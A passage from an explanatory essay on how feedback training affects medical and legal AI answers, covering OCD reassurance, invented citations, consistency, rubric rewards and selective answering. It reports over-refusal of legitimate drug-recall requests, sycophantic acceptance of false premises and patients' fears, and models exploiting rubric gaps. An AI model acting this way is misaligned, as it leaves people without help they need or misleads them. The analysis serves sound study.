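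After tuning, the models also refused some legitimate requests. In a test of 20, half of which concerned real drug recalls, the tuned GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and the tuned Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals. But refusing to help announce a real recall could leave people taking a dangerous drug, and with only 20 requests, the true rate of needless refusals is very uncertain.

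The researchers attribute the original failure to training that puts helpfulness first. That is plausible, since InstructGPT's labellers were told to prioritize helpfulness, but the study did not compare any model before and after RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning alone can teach a model to follow instructions, and a base model might well have continued the letter too. The fine-tuning results do show that the models had the knowledge they needed and that the training examples determined whether they used it.

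All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested mostly newer models with a different set of messages. Some almost never agreed inappropriately and others often did, so a user cannot assume that a particular developer has dealt with the problem.

### Mental health: one median, two kinds of model

Psychiatry had the lowest median score of the six named specialties in InclusionMed's results, at 49.4. It was the weakest specialty for five of the ten models, with scores from 23.0 to 45.4. For four others it was the best or second best, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored about 70. Models of similar age and overall strength can therefore differ widely in this field. These were clinicians' questions, though, and a model that helps a psychiatrist choose a medicine may still respond badly to a person in crisis.

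Whether a model responds well to crises and delusions depends on whose standard the graders apply. In OpenAI's own test, an updated GPT-5 fell short of the company's guidelines in 8% of difficult mental-health conversations. Even full compliance would not show that the answers were good, since the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about subjects like these.

Reassurance can be harmful even when it is accurate. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) considers people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The best-supported psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, has patients face what they fear without performing the ritual that normally relieves the fear. Someone afraid of contamination might touch a door handle and then not wash. Patients learn by comparing the catastrophe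 they predicted with what happens, so they have to stay uncertain long enough to notice the difference.

Asking "Could I have caught HIV from that door handle?" is itself a ritual if the purpose is to end the uncertainty. Relatives eventually tire of answering. A chatbot replies at once, as often as the patient asks, and will rephrase its answer until it fits the exact doubt. Zaboski and colleagues suggest three ways in which this could undermine treatment:

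- The model offers more certainty, better fitted to the fear, than any person could.
- A sycophantic model may accept the patient's framing and list remote dangers, which confirms the fear that treatment is meant to disprove.
- The model takes over the role of the relative who always gives in, but a therapist cannot teach it to stop.

These are hypotheses, and the researchers point out that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI weakens this kind of learning. They also note that a person who answered instantly and without limit would do the same damage. They propose experiments that vary how certain and how quick the replies are while keeping the source the same, to separate the effect of the reassurance from the effect of its coming from a machine.

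The link to human feedback is equally untested, though the mechanism is easy to see. A rater who reads one calm, correct reply about door handles has good reason to prefer it. The harm comes from repeating such replies, which a reward that scores each answer separately doesn't measure. The usual remedies for poor calibration might even make matters worse, since a model that is rightly certain about door handles gives the patient the certainty they are seeking. Developers would have to reward a model for kindly pointing out the repetition, which means collecting judgements of whole conversations or of several conversations with the same person.

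### Law: invented citations and false premises

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The case shows that such errors happen and that professionals can miss them, but not how often.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reports measurements for five small specialist models of the kind a law firm or hospital might run on its own computers. Automatic checks rejected between 5% and 34% of the answers these models gave on tests in their own fields, which included medicine, finance and mathematics as well as law. One of the five was Saul-7B, a legal model with 7 billion parameters, and the checks included legal citations. All five are much weaker than the leading general-purpose models, so the figures are a reason for caution about cheap local systems but a poor guide to the best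 current models.

An automated citation check also confirms only that a decision exists and that the volume and page match. It is much harder to establish that the decision supports the point, that no later court has overruled it, and that it applies in the user's jurisdiction. A brief with correct citations can still be wrong on any of these points, and a tenant reading it could not tell.

Invented citations probably originate in pre-training rather than in human feedback. In the theory of Kalai and colleagues, pre-training leads models to make up facts that follow little pattern, such as birthdays. Case names and page numbers also follow little pattern, so pre-training alone should produce invented citations. Later training can make them more or less common, depending on how it rewards guessing.

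Accepting false premises is a more likely result of training on feedback. Suppose a tenant asks how to claim the 60-day grace period on rent when the local law has none. A model that tries to fulfil every request will explain how to claim it. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. If the cause was a lack of such prompts in its training, better examples could correct the problem, as they did for drug names in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. It would take testing to know whether examples about drugs also improve answers about tenancy law.

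### Why 97% can be too low

A model can have a high average score without being consistently correct. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this gap on tasks that almost anyone can do, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Their 544 prompts come in families of four close variants. They gave each prompt to 18 models more than once and measured how often a model was right on a single try and how often it stayed right across repeats and variants.

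The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When they had to be right consistently, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once in four attempts, so the drop reflects inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

Chance alone could explain a drop of about this size. If each attempt succeeds 97% of the time and the errors are independent, four attempts in a row all succeed about 89% of the time (0.97^4). Someone managing a chronic illness may well ask twenty questions in a month, and twenty attempts in a row all succeed only 54% of the time.

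The exact figures do not apply to medicine. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the test overstates how often models fail on easy tasks. Errors in perceiving images also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, whereas most people describe their symptoms in words. The main concern for a clinic is that a model able to answer a question correctly may not do so every time.

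PhysicianBench shows the same gap in medical work. Its 100 cases contain 670 separate steps, and InclusionMed's ten best models failed 912 of their 6,700 attempts at a step, or about 14%. On average they completed only half of the cases without a mistake, because a case has almost seven steps and one mistake fails the whole case. If errors were independent, only about 38% of cases would have passed, so the errors were somewhat concentrated in certain cases. The models were worst at carrying out actions, such as entering an order, with a median failure rate of 17.4%, compared with 4.9% for finding information in the record.

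Even a low error rate can affect many people when a model is widely used. Before OpenAI released its product for clinicians, physicians judged 99.6% of the answers in 6,924 test conversations safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If each asked one question and 0.4% of the answers were unsafe or inaccurate, about 920,000 people a week would receive a bad answer. The real number could be much higher or lower, because the tests involved a different product and a different kind of user.

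Current benchmarks seldom report how consistently a model gives acceptable answers, which such users would need to know. The InclusionMed project, for example, ran each HealthBench Professional task eight times per model and averaged the grades. The same data could show how often all eight answers were acceptable.

### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can contribute to training by writing the rubrics that a model uses to judge answers. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 sample answers, and turns their comments into rubrics. The company describes these rubrics as tools for measuring models and does not say whether it also uses them as rewards in training. Other developers do use rubrics as rewards, and rubrics written for measurement can easily be used that way.

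A rubric gives a more specific signal than a single preference, but, like a blended score, it can let an answer's strengths outweigh a dangerous error. Suppose a physician awards 4 points for explaining the likely cause of a symptom, 3 for asking about other medicines and 3 for saying when to seek help, and deducts 6 for a wrong dose. An answer that does all three but gets the dose wrong scores 4. A short, safe answer that only says when to seek help scores 3, so training would favour the dangerous one. Treating a wrong dose as an automatic failure would fix this example, just as Microsoft lets a safety judge overrule its reward model.

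If a rubric automatically fails dangerous answers but doesn't penalize needless caution, the safest policy for the model is to send everyone to a doctor, which doesn't help people who have already seen one. The physician writing the rubric therefore also has to decide how many points to deduct for unhelpful refusals. Experts' time is expensive, they disagree, and a model can still exploit whatever the rubric leaves out. A developer that trains a model on one set of rubrics also needs a separate set, preferably written by other physicians, to test whether the model has improved or has only learned to score well on the first set.

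### Doctors' replies as the preferred answers

Feedback from experts in a field can take less work to collect if existing records already contain it. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) applies the whole RLHF procedure to records of doctor-patient conversations. For each question, the doctor's real reply counts as the preferred answer, and the rejected answer comes from a language model instructed to respond like a non-expert. This produces between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs without clinicians having to compare answers.

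The pairs teach a reward model to tell a doctor's reply from an imitation of an amateur's, which is easier than telling a correct reply from an incorrect one. The imitations are written under instructions to stay general and avoid a detailed diagnosis, so the reward model could learn just to favour specific, confident text. A wrong diagnosis stated in detail might then score well. The filters also remove obvious refusals from the rejected side, so the reward model sees few examples in which declining to answer is a mistake. Pairs in which both replies sound professional but only one is correct would teach more, but someone qualified has to write or check them.

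A model can also memorise rare details from its training data, and a rare combination of symptoms may identify a patient. Bhujel limits how much any single conversation can change the model's parameters and adds random noise to each update, which gives a mathematical bound on what the finished model can reveal about any one record. The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn from uncommon cases, including the rare diseases on which a general-purpose model most needs a specialist's help.

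### Looking up sources

A system with retrieval searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt, so the model can use the current guideline or statute instead of relying on what it learned in training. This addresses gaps in the pre-training text and gives the user a source to check. It suits law particularly well because a retrieved judgment is one that exists.

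A model that retrieves sources can still give an answer they don't support. InstructGPT sometimes invented details even when the prompt contained all the necessary information, and newer models can presumably still do this. The search can also return an outdated guideline or a statute from the wrong country. A linked citation makes these mistakes look more trustworthy unless the reader opens the link and understands the source.

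Some evidence suggests that the product built around a model can matter as much as a new version of the model. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional inside the product for clinicians and 48.1 without it. The published scores do not separate the effect of search from the effects of the product's other features. Access to sources is not enough for a high score on that test, since the physicians who scored 43.7 also had access to the web.

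### Answering only when the risk looks low

A system can also withhold its lowest-confidence answers. Khosravi and Huo developed a method to do this under a contract. In their main example, a hospital runs its own model, and no more than 5% of the answers it releases may fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and guideline citations. The system generates five answers to each question, takes the most common one, and measures confidence by how much the answers agree.

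Suppose the hospital tries this on 1,000 questions, with the following invented results:

| Answers that agree | Questions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 4 of 5 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| 3 of 5 or fewer | 200 | 72 | 36% |

Releasing every answer gives an error rate of 10%, twice the 5% limit. If the system releases an answer only when at least four of the five agree, it makes 28 errors in 800 answers, or 3.5%, and meets the limit. It withholds the other 200 answers. These include 72 wrong answers and 128 right ones, so it withholds almost two right answers for every error it prevents. People whose questions got exactly four matching answers still face an error rate of 8%, above the limit, because the contract limits only the average error rate.

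The hospital cannot know these error rates in advance, and they change as the model does. Khosravi and Huo therefore keep a running score for each possible threshold, starting at 1. Whenever an answer meets the threshold, the score is multiplied by

1 + λα if the answer passes the check, or 1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails

where α is the limit, here 0.05, and λ is a small stake that the method sets from the results so far. The score works like a gambler's money. If the true failure rate is at or above the limit, the bets are fair or losing ones, so the chance of the score ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. A score that climbs high enough is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe, at whatever moment the hospital looks. The system then uses the most permissive threshold that has passed.

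With this protection, the system releases nothing until the first threshold passes. With 15 candidate thresholds and a 5% chance of wrongly certifying one of them, a score has to reach about 490. At the error rates in the table, the method's formulas imply that the system would need roughly 17,000 questions before it could release answers on which all five attempts agree, and roughly 40,000 before it could release those on which only four agree. A less strict limit or a better measure of confidence would shorten the wait considerably.

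Of ten methods tested on eight benchmarks, only this one met its guarantee and still released answers in every setting. The guarantee allows a small excess over the limit, which shrinks as the number of released answers grows. It also applies only to what the check examines. The method is most useful when the verdict comes after an answer has gone out, for example from a pharmacist who reviews the day's answers. If the check can run beforehand, the hospital could block every answer that fails.

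Agreement between attempts is an imperfect sign of truth, as the TruthfulQA results showed, and a misconception that the model repeats in all five attempts would pass the check. For a conversation about suicide, there may be no check to run, and withholding a reply is not a safe default. A hospital can have a nurse answer when the model doesn't, but a person alone with a chatbot at night may have nobody else to ask. A model's attempts tend to disagree most on subjects it learned little about, so people with rare diseases or disputes under the law of a small country would get answers least often.
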